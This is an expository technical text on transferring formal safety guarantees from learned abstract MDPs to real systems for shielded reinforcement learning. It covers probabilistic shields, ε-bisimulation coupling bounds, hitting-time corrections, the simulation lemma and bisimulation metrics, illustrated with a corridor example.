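# Transferring formal guarantees from a learned abstraction to the real system

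## Shields, learned abstractions and the guarantee to be carried over

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it will try harmful actions along the way. One standard remedy is a shield, a separate component that restricts the agent to actions that keep the risk of breaking a safety rule below a set level. Computing a shield requires a model of the environment. If engineers know the environment's probabilities, they can prove that the shielded agent is safe. In most applications they do not know them, so they fit a simplified model to data and use it to compute the shield. The proof then applies to the model, and how much it implies about the real system depends on how wrong the model is, in which states, and for which behaviour of the agent.

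### Runs, labels and bad prefixes

An environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function scores the states or transitions. A policy assigns to each history of states and actions a probability distribution over the agent's next action, and a memoryless policy uses only the current state. Together, an MDP and a policy determine a probability distribution over runs, which are whole sequences of states and actions. The true system is the real environment, described as an MDP with unknown transition probabilities.

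Safety rules usually concern a few facts about a state, such as whether a robot has fallen or a valve is open. A labelling function labels each state with the facts that hold in it. A specification in linear temporal logic (LTL) defines which sequences of labels are acceptable. LTL adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, G φ that it holds at every step from now on, F φ that it holds at some step, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. "Never fall" becomes G ¬fallen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields to reinforcement learning, uses a richer example: a 100-litre hot water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

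Both are safety specifications, meaning that any run that violates them does so within finitely many steps. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of labels that violates the specification however it continues. Every safety specification has a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads labels one at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the labels so far form a bad prefix. Two states are enough for "never fall", but the valve rule needs a few more because the automaton has to count the seconds since the last switch. Complicated formulas can require very large automata. *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties* gives the size of an automaton that accepts all the bad prefixes as doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

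The automaton turns a rule about whole histories into a rule about states. The product of the MDP and the automaton pairs each MDP state with the automaton's current state. A run violates the specification exactly when it reaches one of a set of unsafe states in this product, so the violation probability is the probability of ever reaching that set.

### What a shield promises

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it supplies a list of permitted actions at each step, or after it, where it replaces an action only if it is unsafe. In both positions, the shield is computed by looking ahead to an action's later effects. For example, water enters a tank at up to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it once the level is above 93 litres.

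That number depends on an abstraction, here a coarse, handwritten description of how the tank can behave, which must allow everything the real tank can do. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank, even with the shield working as designed. Alshiekh and colleagues make this condition explicit in their correctness proof, where the specification can fail only after the environment has done something the abstraction rules out.

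Absolute guarantees of this kind are often too strict for random environments, where nearly every action carries some risk. A probabilistic shield allows a violation probability of up to a threshold p. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce this threshold with a risk budget. They first compute, for each state, a close upper bound β on the smallest violation probability that any policy could achieve from there. Every run starts with a budget of p, and with each action the agent also chooses a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its β. For example, if p = 0.02 and the first action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent could assign 0.03 to one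 and 0.01 to the other, if their β values permit it. An unsafe state has a β of 1, so it must receive a budget of at least 1. Since the expected budget never rises above p, the probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole run cannot exceed p. This guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known.

Papers on shielding define the safety threshold differently. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) normally permits an action if the agent could afterwards still stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. It ignores the risk that the run has already taken. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores past risk, to keep the computation tractable. Under such a rule, risk can accumulate.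 If each of 100 steps offers an action with a new 1 percent risk, and θ is 0.01, the shield permits the action every time, and an agent that always takes it violates safety with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. A threshold p on the whole run from the initial state rules this out, and this stronger guarantee is the one we would like to carry over to the real system.

### The learned model and its embedding

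A learned abstraction consists of a smaller MDP, whose transition function P̄ is learned from data, and an embedding φ, which maps each real state to an abstract state. For example, φ may map a camera image or a long vector of joint angles to a handful of bits. When a trained neural network produces the abstract states, the smaller MDP is called a latent MDP. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a latent MDP with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it. Because the code is discrete, standard model checkers (programs that compute the probability of satisfying a specification) can analyse the latent MDP.

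The embedding has to preserve labels. If it mapped a real state in which the robot has fallen to an abstract state labelled "upright", the fall would not count as a violation in the model, and comparing probabilities could not reveal it. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some bits of the code for the labels.

A latent policy takes only the abstract state as input, so it can run in both the latent MDP and the true system. In the latent MDP, it picks an action directly from the current abstract state. In the true system, the embedding first converts the real state into an abstract one, and the policy then picks an action. If the model also simplifies the actions, a second map converts that choice into a real action. The policy therefore has one violation probability in the latent MDP, which a model checker can compute, and another in the true system, which is the one that matters.

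In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the shield reads only the abstract state, while the agent may use the full real state and its history. A policy is compliant if it chooses only actions the shield allows. A compliant policy can act differently in real states that share an abstract state, so compliant policies form a much larger class than latent policies.

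The same paper provides some evidence that shields computed on learned models do fail. For media-streaming, gridworld and Pacman tasks, the experimenters estimated each transition probability by its observed frequency, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, and computed shields as if the estimates were exact. At small to moderate sample sizes, these shields frequently missed the required safety probability, even though the agents often earned high rewards. Shields that guard against a whole set of possible models met the requirement. The measurements are coarse, with 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, but the result is expected, because a shield can allow a dangerous action when the estimated probability of a dangerous transition is too low.

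### Two distances between distributions

The abstraction error measures how wrong the model is at a real state s and action a. It is the distance between two distributions over next abstract states. The first is the true system's distribution over next real states, mapped through the embedding φ. The second is the model's prediction, P̄(· | φ(s), a). Most of the literature measures this distance in one of two ways.

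The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(μ, ν) = max over events A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

For finitely many outcomes, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the outcomes' probabilities (Gibbs and Su, 2002, *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*). Jacobs (2024), in *Drawing with Distance*, gives an example with two urns. The first holds 8 green balls and 2 blue ones, and the second holds 5 red, 4 green and 1 blue. The probabilities of drawing red, green and blue differ by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1, so the total variation distance is 0.5. The event "the ball is red" attains this distance, since its probability is 0 for the first urn and 0.5 for the second.

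Total variation takes no account of how far apart the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats a distribution as a heap of probability mass and is the least average distance over which one must move the mass to turn one heap into the other:

W(μ, ν) = min over couplings of the expected value of d(X, Y).

Here d is the distance between outcomes, and a coupling is a joint distribution of X and Y in which X follows μ and Y follows ν. It describes a plan for moving probability mass from μ to ν. Suppose a model places a robot at 2 or 3 metres along a track, with probability 0.5 each. In reality the robot is at 2 metres with probability 0.5, at 3 metres with probability 0.4 and at 7 metres with probability 0.1. The optimal plan moves a mass of 0.1 over 4 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 metres. If the probability of 0.1 were at 3.05 metres instead of 7, the Wasserstein distance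 would drop to 0.005 metres, while the total variation distance would be 0.1 in both cases.

This difference matters for safety because a violation is an event, and its probability can differ sharply between distributions that are a tiny Wasserstein distance apart. If the track ends at 3.04 metres, the model in the second case gives a probability of 0 for running off it, while the true probability is 0.1, even though the Wasserstein distance is half a centimetre. Total variation distance bounds such a gap directly, but Wasserstein distance bounds it only under further assumptions about the space or the functions on it. On a finite set of states, Gibbs and Su prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest distance between distinct states, and at most the total variation distance times the largest. If all distinct states are at distance 1 from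 each other, as in the discrete latent models of Delgrange and colleagues, the two measures are equal. On infinite sets the lower bound disappears, and the Wasserstein distance can shrink to 0 while the total variation distance stays at 1.

### A corridor

A small example shows how such an error affects a safety guarantee. A robot walks along a corridor with a drop on one side, and the specification is G ¬fallen. The abstraction has three states: the corridor, a safe exit and the bottom of the drop. All real positions in the corridor map to the single corridor state and, for simplicity, behave alike. At each step in the corridor, the robot stays there, reaches the exit or falls. It never leaves the exit or the bottom of the drop.

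| Next state from the corridor | Model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Safe exit | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Still in the corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Let v be the probability of a violation starting from the corridor. The robot can fall at once, or stay and face the same risk again, so v = 0.001 + 0.9v in the model, which gives v = 0.01. In the true system, v = 0.003 + 0.9v, which gives v = 0.03. A shield with threshold p = 0.02 would therefore let the robot into the corridor, though the real risk is 1.5 times the threshold. Yet the model looks very accurate when measured by the total variation error of a single step, which is only (0.002 + 0.002)/2 = 0.002.

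### The inequality and what can weaken it

For a given policy, the statement to aim for is

true violation probability ≤ model violation probability + error term.

If a shield keeps the model's violation probability at or below p, the true probability is at most p plus the error term. Safety requires only this upper bound, since a model that overstates the danger only reduces reward. The bound is useful only if the error term is small compared with p, and it is vacuous once the sum reaches 1. In the corridor, the smallest valid error term is 0.02, which is as large as the threshold. It is ten times the one-step error because model errors accumulate over the steps of a run.

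Published guarantees often have this general form but are weaker. Some bound the gap only on average. Delgrange and colleagues average the difference between real and latent values over the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. Suppose the robot spends 1 percent of its time in the corridor and the model is exact everywhere else. The average one-step error, or local loss, falls to 0.00002, but the risk on entering the corridor is still three times the predicted one. The global loss, the largest error over all states and actions, would be the full 0.002, but establishing a bound on it requires covering states that the agent may hardly ever have visited.

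The range of policies that a guarantee covers matters as much. The local loss is measured only under the policy that produced the data. If the agent could also run down the corridor but this policy never does, the model's error about running adds nothing to the loss, however large it is. That may be acceptable for checking a finished policy before its release, but it is not enough for a shield, which is meant to let an agent keep learning and should therefore guarantee safety for every compliant policy. The soundness theorem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers all compliant policies on the true MDP, provided that the learned set of models contains the true transition probabilities.

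That condition depends on a finite sample, so it holds only with a stated confidence, which is 0.95 in the paper's experiments. This confidence is a probability over the data used to learn the model, whereas p is a probability over runs. With confidence 0.95 and p = 0.02, there is up to a 5 percent chance that the sample was misleading, in which case the theorem puts no limit on violations. The overall probability of a violation in a run could therefore be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. Lowering this bound to near 0.02 requires a much higher confidence, and so more data.

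Discounting is the least visible of these weakenings. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The bounds of Delgrange and colleagues discount violations in the same way, so a late fall counts for less than an early one. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of falling in the true corridor is 0.0027 / 0.19, or about 0.014. A guarantee that this value is at most 0.02 would therefore be correct, although the robot falls with probability 0.03. Moving γ towards 1 narrows that gap, but it also increases the factor γ / (1 − γ) that multiplies the local loss in their error term, from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 999 at γ = 0.999.

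## How one-step model errors add up to a violation probability

In the corridor, the model's violation probability differed from the true one by ten times the one-step error. That factor comes from the time the robot spends there, so a general bound has to account for time. Researchers in formal verification and in reinforcement learning derived such bounds separately, using nearly the same arguments.

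Fixing a latent policy determines the actions and so turns an MDP into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and on chance. If the policy has memory, the memory becomes part of the state. The latent MDP and the true system are then two labelled chains, and the task is to bound the difference between their violation probabilities.

### Running the two chains side by side

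Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, compare chains by means of ε-bisimulation, a notion that Desharnais, Laviolette and Tracol introduced in 2008. A symmetric relation R between states is an ε-bisimulation if any two related states s and t carry the same labels and satisfy, for every set A of states,

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε.

Here P(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A in one step, and R(A) is the set of all states related to some member of A. The probability of moving from t into R(A) is at most ε lower than the probability of moving from s into A. Two states are ε-bisimilar if some ε-bisimulation relates them. If s and t are ε₁-bisimilar, and t and u are ε₂-bisimilar, then s and u are (ε₁ + ε₂)-bisimilar. An engineer who compresses a learned model a second time therefore has to add the two errors.

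For a learned abstraction, the natural relation pairs each real state s with its abstract state φ(s). Suppose the embedding preserves labels and the abstraction error in total variation is at most ε in every real state under the fixed policy. Then this relation is an ε-bisimulation, because total variation bounds the difference in probability for every event. The global loss in total variation is therefore always a valid ε. The local loss may not be, because it is only an average and the inequality has to hold for every related pair. In the corridor example, ε = 0.002.

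*A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formulation. From any related pair of states, we can draw the two next states jointly so that each has its correct distribution and the two are again related with probability at least 1 − ε. Such a joint draw is a coupling, as in the definition of the Wasserstein distance.

Now run the model and the true system together, starting from a related pair. As long as they are related, each step keeps them related with probability at least 1 − ε, so they stay together for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. During that time they produce identical labels. If a property depends only on the labels up to step k, it can hold in one chain and fail in the other only when the two have come apart. Its probabilities in the two chains therefore differ by at most

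1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε.

Bian and Abate prove this by induction on k, including for chains with uncountably many states. The difficult part is splitting the transitions of two related states into matching pieces. For this they use a known extension of Hall's theorem, a classical result on when every element of one set can be paired with a different element of another. The bound applies to every LTL formula with a time limit of k steps, because such a formula defines a set of label sequences. The bound also limits how well testing can distinguish the model from the real system. If an observer sees k steps of a single run and guesses which of the two produced it, with both equally likely beforehand, the guess is correct with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ), which is 0.51 for ten steps in the corridor.

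No smaller bound holds for all ε-bisimilar states. Bian and Abate show this with two states. The first loops forever, and the second moves to a state labelled "a" with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. The probability of reaching "a" within k steps is 0 from the first state and 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ from the second. If "a" stands for an accident, the first state represents a model in which accidents are impossible, and the second represents a real system in which each step carries a small risk of one.

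The definition needs the words "for every set A". Some earlier papers compared only sets that are closed under R, meaning that they contain every state related to one of their members, and Bian and Abate show that this weaker test can fail badly. In a long row of states, the chance of an accident at the next step can rise from 0 at one end to 1 at the other in increments of at most ε. If each state is related to its neighbours, a closed set that contains one of these states must contain them all. Two further states, one leading to the harmless end and the other to the fatal end, therefore pass the weaker test, although their probabilities of an accident within two steps are 0 and 1.

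### What the finite-horizon bound gives in practice

With ε = 0.002, the bound for the corridor is about 0.02 at 10 steps and 0.86 at 1,000 steps. The true gap after 10 steps is 0.013, so the bound is reasonable there. At 1,000 steps the bound is nearly useless, because the gap settled at 0.02 much earlier.

This is consistent with the tightness result. In the two-state example, a run is exposed to the same error at every step until its accident. In the corridor, the robot usually leaves after about ten steps, and the model makes no error from then on, but the bound still adds an error term at every step. The same thing happens in continuous time. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) points out that the corresponding bounds converge to 1 exponentially fast, although the true differences are usually much smaller, partly because runs that have already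 reached the goal can add no further error.

Bian and Abate describe a second source of looseness, which comes from when random outcomes are decided. Two states can both produce the label sequences a, a, b and a, a, c with probability ½ each, even though one leads to a state where b and c are still equally likely and the other's first step determines which will occur. The two states can't be distinguished by their labels alone, yet they are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below ½. A learned model could have the same problem with a hidden fault in a robot, for example. If the model treats the failure as random at the moment it happens, rather than as the result of an existing fault, it may predict the violation probability perfectly and still have a large one-step error.

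For short horizons and fine models, the bound can be informative. Bian and Abate model the weather at a resort by whether it rains and by a continuous humidity level, which they divide into 1,000 cells. In the finite model, the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three is 0.3654, and the exact value is 0.3658. They give an error margin of 0.003, but their theorem about the division into cells supports only ε = 0.002 here, which would make the margin 0.006. The actual error is about 0.0004, several times smaller than either margin.

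When only the first n steps matter, the two chains need to match only for those steps. *Sound Approximate and Asymptotic Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL* (Bartoletti, Murgia and Zunino, 2023) uses a relation with this requirement. One of its examples compares an ideal combination padlock with a real one that an adversary can open by guessing. The two are similar for a limited number of attempts but not in the long run. The added error grows only linearly in n, even though the results cover PCTL, a logic in which statements about probabilities can be nested.

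### Runs without a time limit

A safety specification such as "never fall" has no time limit, and the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ tends to 1 as the number of steps k grows. Better proofs alone cannot fix this, because for any ε above 0, Spork and colleagues give three states that are pairwise ε-bisimilar but reach a goal with probabilities 0, ½ and 1.

Suppose one state loops forever, while another stays where it is with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves to the goal. The two states carry the same label, and their one-step behaviour differs by only ε. Over an unlimited run, the second state is certain to reach the goal and the first never will. If the goal is an accident, a model with only a small one-step error can therefore predict a risk of 0 when the true risk is 1.

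The trouble arises because the relation pairs a state that can never reach the goal with one that can. Spork and colleagues therefore give a separate label to exactly those states from which the goal is unreachable. Related states must have equal labels, so the relation can no longer make such pairs. A run is now decided once it reaches either the goal or a state with the new label. If N is the number of steps until then, the two probabilities of reaching the goal differ by at most

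ε × E(N).

This follows from the coupling argument. While the two chains are still together, they are either both undecided or both decided with the same outcome. Separating can make their outcomes differ only if it happens while they are undecided, so the n-th step adds at most ε times the probability that the run is still undecided just before it. The sum of these probabilities over all n is the expected number of steps to a decision. Since the relation is symmetric, this expectation can be taken for either chain, so a model checker can compute it on the model.

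In the corridor, a run is decided with probability 0.1 at each step, so the expected number of steps is 10 in both chains. The bound is 0.002 × 10 = 0.02, exactly the true gap. Spork and colleagues show that the bound is tight in general with an example of much the same form. A decision takes 1/p steps on average, and the two states reach the goal with probabilities ½ and ½ − ε/p. The sum can also stop after k steps, which gives a better finite-horizon bound than before:

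| Steps in the corridor | True gap | 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ | ε × expected undecided steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.86 | 0.020 |
| No limit | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |

The bound in the last column matches the true gap at every horizon because the model is off by the full ε at every undecided step, always in the same direction. In a larger system, errors would differ between states and partly cancel, so the bound would be looser.

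The new label means that a violation is impossible from certain states of the true system, and a small ε does not establish this. Suppose the real robot could fall from the "safe" exit with probability 0.0001 per step. The abstraction error at the exit would be 0.0001, a twentieth of the error in the corridor, yet over an unlimited run the robot would fall with probability 1. The theorem would not apply, because the exit's label would be false. No finite amount of data can show that the probability of falling from the exit is exactly zero. Engineers have to ensure this by other means, such as switching the robot off at the exit, or else accept a guarantee that holds only up to a time limit.

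### Specifications given by automata

Most specifications, such as the rule that a valve must keep its setting for three seconds, need memory. Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, show that this memory adds no error. Their δ is the transition error called ε here. If the model and the real system are related with this error, and related states have the same labels, then their products with any deterministic finite automaton are related with the same error. This is because the two automata stay in the same state as long as the two systems produce the same labels. Since a finite automaton can recognise the bad prefixes of any safety specification, the bounds above for "never fall" extend to all safety specifications, provided we count the steps until a decision in the product.

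Haesaert and colleagues also handle systems whose actions have not yet been chosen. They require that, for every action in the model, the real system has an action that keeps the model and the system related with probability at least 1 − ε. A controller designed on the model can then run on the real system.

Their method also avoids multiplying a worst-case error by a time. Model checkers usually compute the probability of reaching a target by working backwards, replacing the value of each state by the average value of its successors. Haesaert and colleagues subtract ε after every such step and replace negative results by 0. For the corridor, take the target "reach the exit without falling". The value v of the corridor state then satisfies

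v = 0.099 + 0.9v − 0.002,

so v = 0.97, compared with 0.99 in the uncorrected model. If the exit is safe for good, the violation probability is at most 0.03, which is again the true value.

One can also bound the probability of a violation directly, by adding ε at each step instead of subtracting it. Over an unlimited horizon, adding 0.002 per step would also raise the value of the safe exit to 1, even though nothing can go wrong there, so the exit's value must be held at 0. The equation for the corridor is then v = 0.001 + 0.9v + 0.002, which gives v = 0.03 as before.

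Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems*, prove that the correction is at most ε times the mean time to reach the target. That mean is infinite if some runs never reach the target, as when the robot falls. They therefore measure the time until a run reaches either the target or an absorbing set, which is a set of states that excludes the target and that a run can never leave. Stopping at the absorbing set serves the same purpose as the extra label of Spork and colleagues, whose theorem is a special case of Haesaert and Soudjani's result.

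Two case studies by Haesaert and Soudjani illustrate the size of these errors. In one, they reduce a three-dimensional linear system to a single dimension, which introduces a transition error of 0.03 per step. With that error, the hitting-time bound is vacuous if the expected decision time exceeds 33 steps. The other case study, a robot that delivers a package, has no transition error. Its controller continually corrects the robot's actions, which keeps the robot within 0.6 units of its position in the model, on a field 20 units wide. This position error does not accumulate, but the calculation must use the worst label within 0.6 units, which in effect enlarges every obstacle by that much. The dynamics are known in both cases, and the corrections rely on this. When the dynamics are learned, the same method requires proof that the controller can keep the real state close to the modelled one.

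### The simulation lemma of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own version of this result, the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh prove in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). If an estimated model of an MDP is accurate enough, every policy earns nearly the same return over T steps in the model as in the real MDP. The lemma justifies planning on the model that their algorithm estimates while exploring an unknown MDP. The algorithm treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough.

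For a return within η of the true one, Kearns and Singh require each transition probability to be correct to within the order of (η / (N T G))², where N here is the number of states and G is the largest payoff a run of T steps can bring. The square arises because they compare runs path by path. A small absolute error in a very unlikely transition can be a large relative error, so they first set aside all runs that use such transitions and then bound the relative error on the rest. With three states, 1,000 steps, η = 0.02 and a payoff of 1 for a run that ends in a violation, the required accuracy is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, ignoring constant factors. The coupling bound kε ≤ 0.02 requires only a total variation error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. The difference hardly mattered to Kearns and Singh because they only needed the number of visits to be polynomial, and it grows as the fourth power of N T G / η.

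Later versions of the lemma measure the error of a whole next-state distribution at once. With rewards between 0 and 1 that the model gets exactly right, the usual bound on the difference in discounted value is γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is again the total variation error per step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this is too large when γ is close to 1. The standard proof lets the model misplace a new share ε of the probability at every step, and eventually these shares add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that the two state distributions have in common. At least a fraction 1 − ε of it survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains. This is the coupling bound of Bian and Abate in another form, and it leads to

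1 / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, the largest possible value is 1,000. The old bound is 1,998, which is vacuous because it exceeds that maximum, while the new bound is about 666. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds in general, using a state that loops forever in one MDP and is left with probability ε per step in the other. Bian and Abate had used essentially the same example seven years earlier.

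Without discounting, the old bound over H steps is εH(H − 1)/2, which grows quadratically with the horizon, whereas kε grows linearly. The old bound applies to a sum of rewards, and a run that goes astray early can lose reward at every later step, whereas a violation counts only once. The tight bound of Lobel and Parr also grows quadratically while εH is small, and levels off to linear growth only later. It is therefore better to bound a violation probability directly than to treat it as an ordinary sum of rewards.

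The same reasoning applies with discounting. A discounted violation probability never exceeds 1, so the standard proof bounds its error by γε / (1 − γ). The factor γ / (1 − γ) also appears in the error term of Delgrange and colleagues. Lobel and Parr note that a discount factor can be read as a probability 1 − γ of stopping at each step. A run then lasts γ / (1 − γ) steps on average, so this is a hitting-time bound, ε times the average run length. However, the stopping is artificial, and the formula ignores how soon the real run is decided. In the corridor with γ = 0.999, it gives 0.002 × 999, or about 2, although the real run is decided in ten steps on average.

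A smaller γ shrinks the bound, but with γ = 0.9, an accident certain to happen at step 100 has a discounted probability of only about 0.00003. Bartoletti and colleagues reject discounting for cryptographic protocols because it would make a protocol that an attacker is sure to break after a moderate number of steps almost indistinguishable from a secure one.

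## Bisimulation metrics and the temporal properties they bound

The bounds based on ε-bisimulation treat every misprediction of the next state as if it could decide the run, although it often makes little difference. Suppose a robot must take one of two corridors, and its risk of falling is 0.01 in the left one and 0.02 in the right one. The model sends it left with probability 0.5, but the real robot goes left with probability 0.4. The abstraction error is 0.1 in total variation, yet the overall risk of falling is 0.015 in the model and 0.016 in reality. A bisimulation metric weights each misprediction by how differently the two successor states behave afterwards, so it gives a distance of 0.001 here, which is exactly the difference between the two risks.

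### Exact bisimulation

Bisimulation metrics generalise an equivalence that Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined for probabilistic systems in 1989. An equivalence relation, which sorts the states into classes, is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states in the same class have the same labels and, for every class C, the same probability of moving into C in one step. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class.

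Bisimilar states satisfy every temporal property with the same probability, so verification tools merge them to shrink a model. In *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) report that merging shrinks a model of a communication protocol from 5,192 states to 16.

The definition requires exact equality. In the corridor example, the robot falls with probability 0.001 per step in the model and 0.003 in the true system, so the two corridor states are not bisimilar. They would still not be bisimilar if the true probability were 0.0010001. Estimates from a finite sample are almost never exactly right, so even an excellent learned model will normally not be bisimilar to the true system.

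Two states that are bisimilar under the estimated probabilities may also behave very differently under the real ones. Fatmi and colleagues therefore define robust bisimilarity, which holds only between states that stay close to bisimilar when all probabilities change slightly. If the tool merges only robustly bisimilar states, the protocol model shrinks to 2,765 states instead of 16.

### The distance as a fixed point

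In 1999 Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance between 0 and 1. For two states s and t of a Markov chain with discount factor γ, the distance satisfies

d(s, t) = 1 if the labels of s and t differ,

d(s, t) = γ × W_d(P(· | s), P(· | t)) otherwise.

W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, with d measuring how far apart two outcomes are. Because d is defined in terms of itself, it is computed by iteration, starting with a distance of 0 for every pair of states and applying the rule repeatedly. The values never decrease, and they converge to the smallest solution, which is the bisimulation metric. This is the only solution when γ < 1, but there can be many when γ = 1. For example, if two copies of a safe exit loop forever, the equation for their distance is x = x, which holds for any x. The smallest solution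 gives them the sensible distance of 0. In general, two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

The corridor example places the model and the true system side by side, with "fallen" as the only label. After the first round, the distance is 1 between a fallen state and a non-fallen state, and 0 for all other pairs. In the second round, the optimal plan for the two corridor states matches fallen with fallen, exit with exit and corridor with corridor as far as possible. The remaining mass of 0.002 is at the exit in the model but in the fallen state in the true system, so the distance between the corridor states is 0.002γ. In later rounds, this distance also depends on its own previous value x, and each round replaces x by γ(0.002 + 0.9x).

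| Round | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 |
| 4 | 0.0044 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| Limit | 0.0095 | 0.0182 | 0.0200 |

Each round accounts for one more step of the runs. *Compositional bisimulation metric reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi* (2016) uses such step-limited distances to prove facts about the full metric by induction.

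For γ = 1, *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) describes the distance as the smallest probability that the labels of the two chains ever differ, over all couplings (ways of running the chains jointly step by step). The coupling argument for ε-bisimulation stopped as soon as the chains separated, but here they keep running, and a separation counts only if it later leads to different labels.

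### Which properties the metric bounds

Desharnais and colleagues gave a second definition, based on formulas whose value in a state is a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. A label has the value 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere. *Expressivity of Quantitative Modal Logics* (2021) lists the operations that build larger formulas: the constant 1, the minimum of two formulas, 1 − φ, and max(φ − q, 0) for a constant q. A further operator, next φ, stands for γ times the expected value of φ after one step. The metric is the largest difference that any formula can show:

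d(s, t) = sup over formulas φ of |φ(s) − φ(t)|.

One half of this equation, that no formula's values in s and t differ by more than d(s, t), follows by induction on the formula. If the labels of s and t differ, the distance is already 1. Otherwise every label has the same value in both states, and taking minimums, subtracting from 1 or subtracting a constant never enlarges a difference. The remaining case is next φ. If the successors X of s and Y of t are drawn from any coupling, the expected values of φ differ by at most the average of |φ(X) − φ(Y)|, which by induction is at most the average of d(X, Y). The smallest such average over all couplings is W_d, and multiplying it by γ gives d(s, t). The other half means that no smaller number bounds the difference for every formula.

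Expressing a violation requires one more operator, μ, which applies a formula repeatedly, starting from 0, until its value settles. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is μV.(unsafe ∨ next V), where ∨ takes the maximum and γ = 1. In the corridor, rounds two to four give 0.001, 0.0019 and 0.00271 in the model, and three times as much in the true system. The differences match the last column of the table, so this formula alone attains the whole distance.

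*Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, 2008) expresses the probability of staying safe forever in a similar way. Its logic, the quantitative μ-calculus, also covers ω-regular specifications, those that a finite automaton reading infinite runs can check. These include every LTL formula, such as one requiring a robot to return to its charger infinitely often. For all of these specifications, the undiscounted distance between the two initial states is a valid error term for the violation probability.

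With γ below 1, the metric bounds only the discounted versions of these properties. *Algorithms for Game Metrics* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2008) shows that the discounted metric is never larger than the undiscounted one and that it matches a discounted μ-calculus. It also gives an example in which the metric fails to bound a discounted reward. Two states have rewards of 2 and 2.1, and their successors earn 5 and 8 forever. At γ = 0.9 the metric is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, but the discounted averages differ by 2.71. The metric is smaller because it takes the larger of the immediate and later differences, while the discounted average adds them. This problem doesn't arise for violations, since states with different labels are already at the maximum distance. For rewards, Delgrange and colleagues use a variant that adds the two differences.

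### Thresholds inside formulas

Even when two systems have nearly equal probabilities, a statement that compares a probability with a threshold can be true of one and false of the other. For example, "the robot falls with probability at most 0.02" is true if the probability is 0.0199 and false if it is 0.0201. In PCTL, such statements can be nested, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the robot never enters a state from which it falls within ten steps with probability above 0.01". A tiny error can change whether the inner statement is true in many states at once, which may change the outer probability a great deal.

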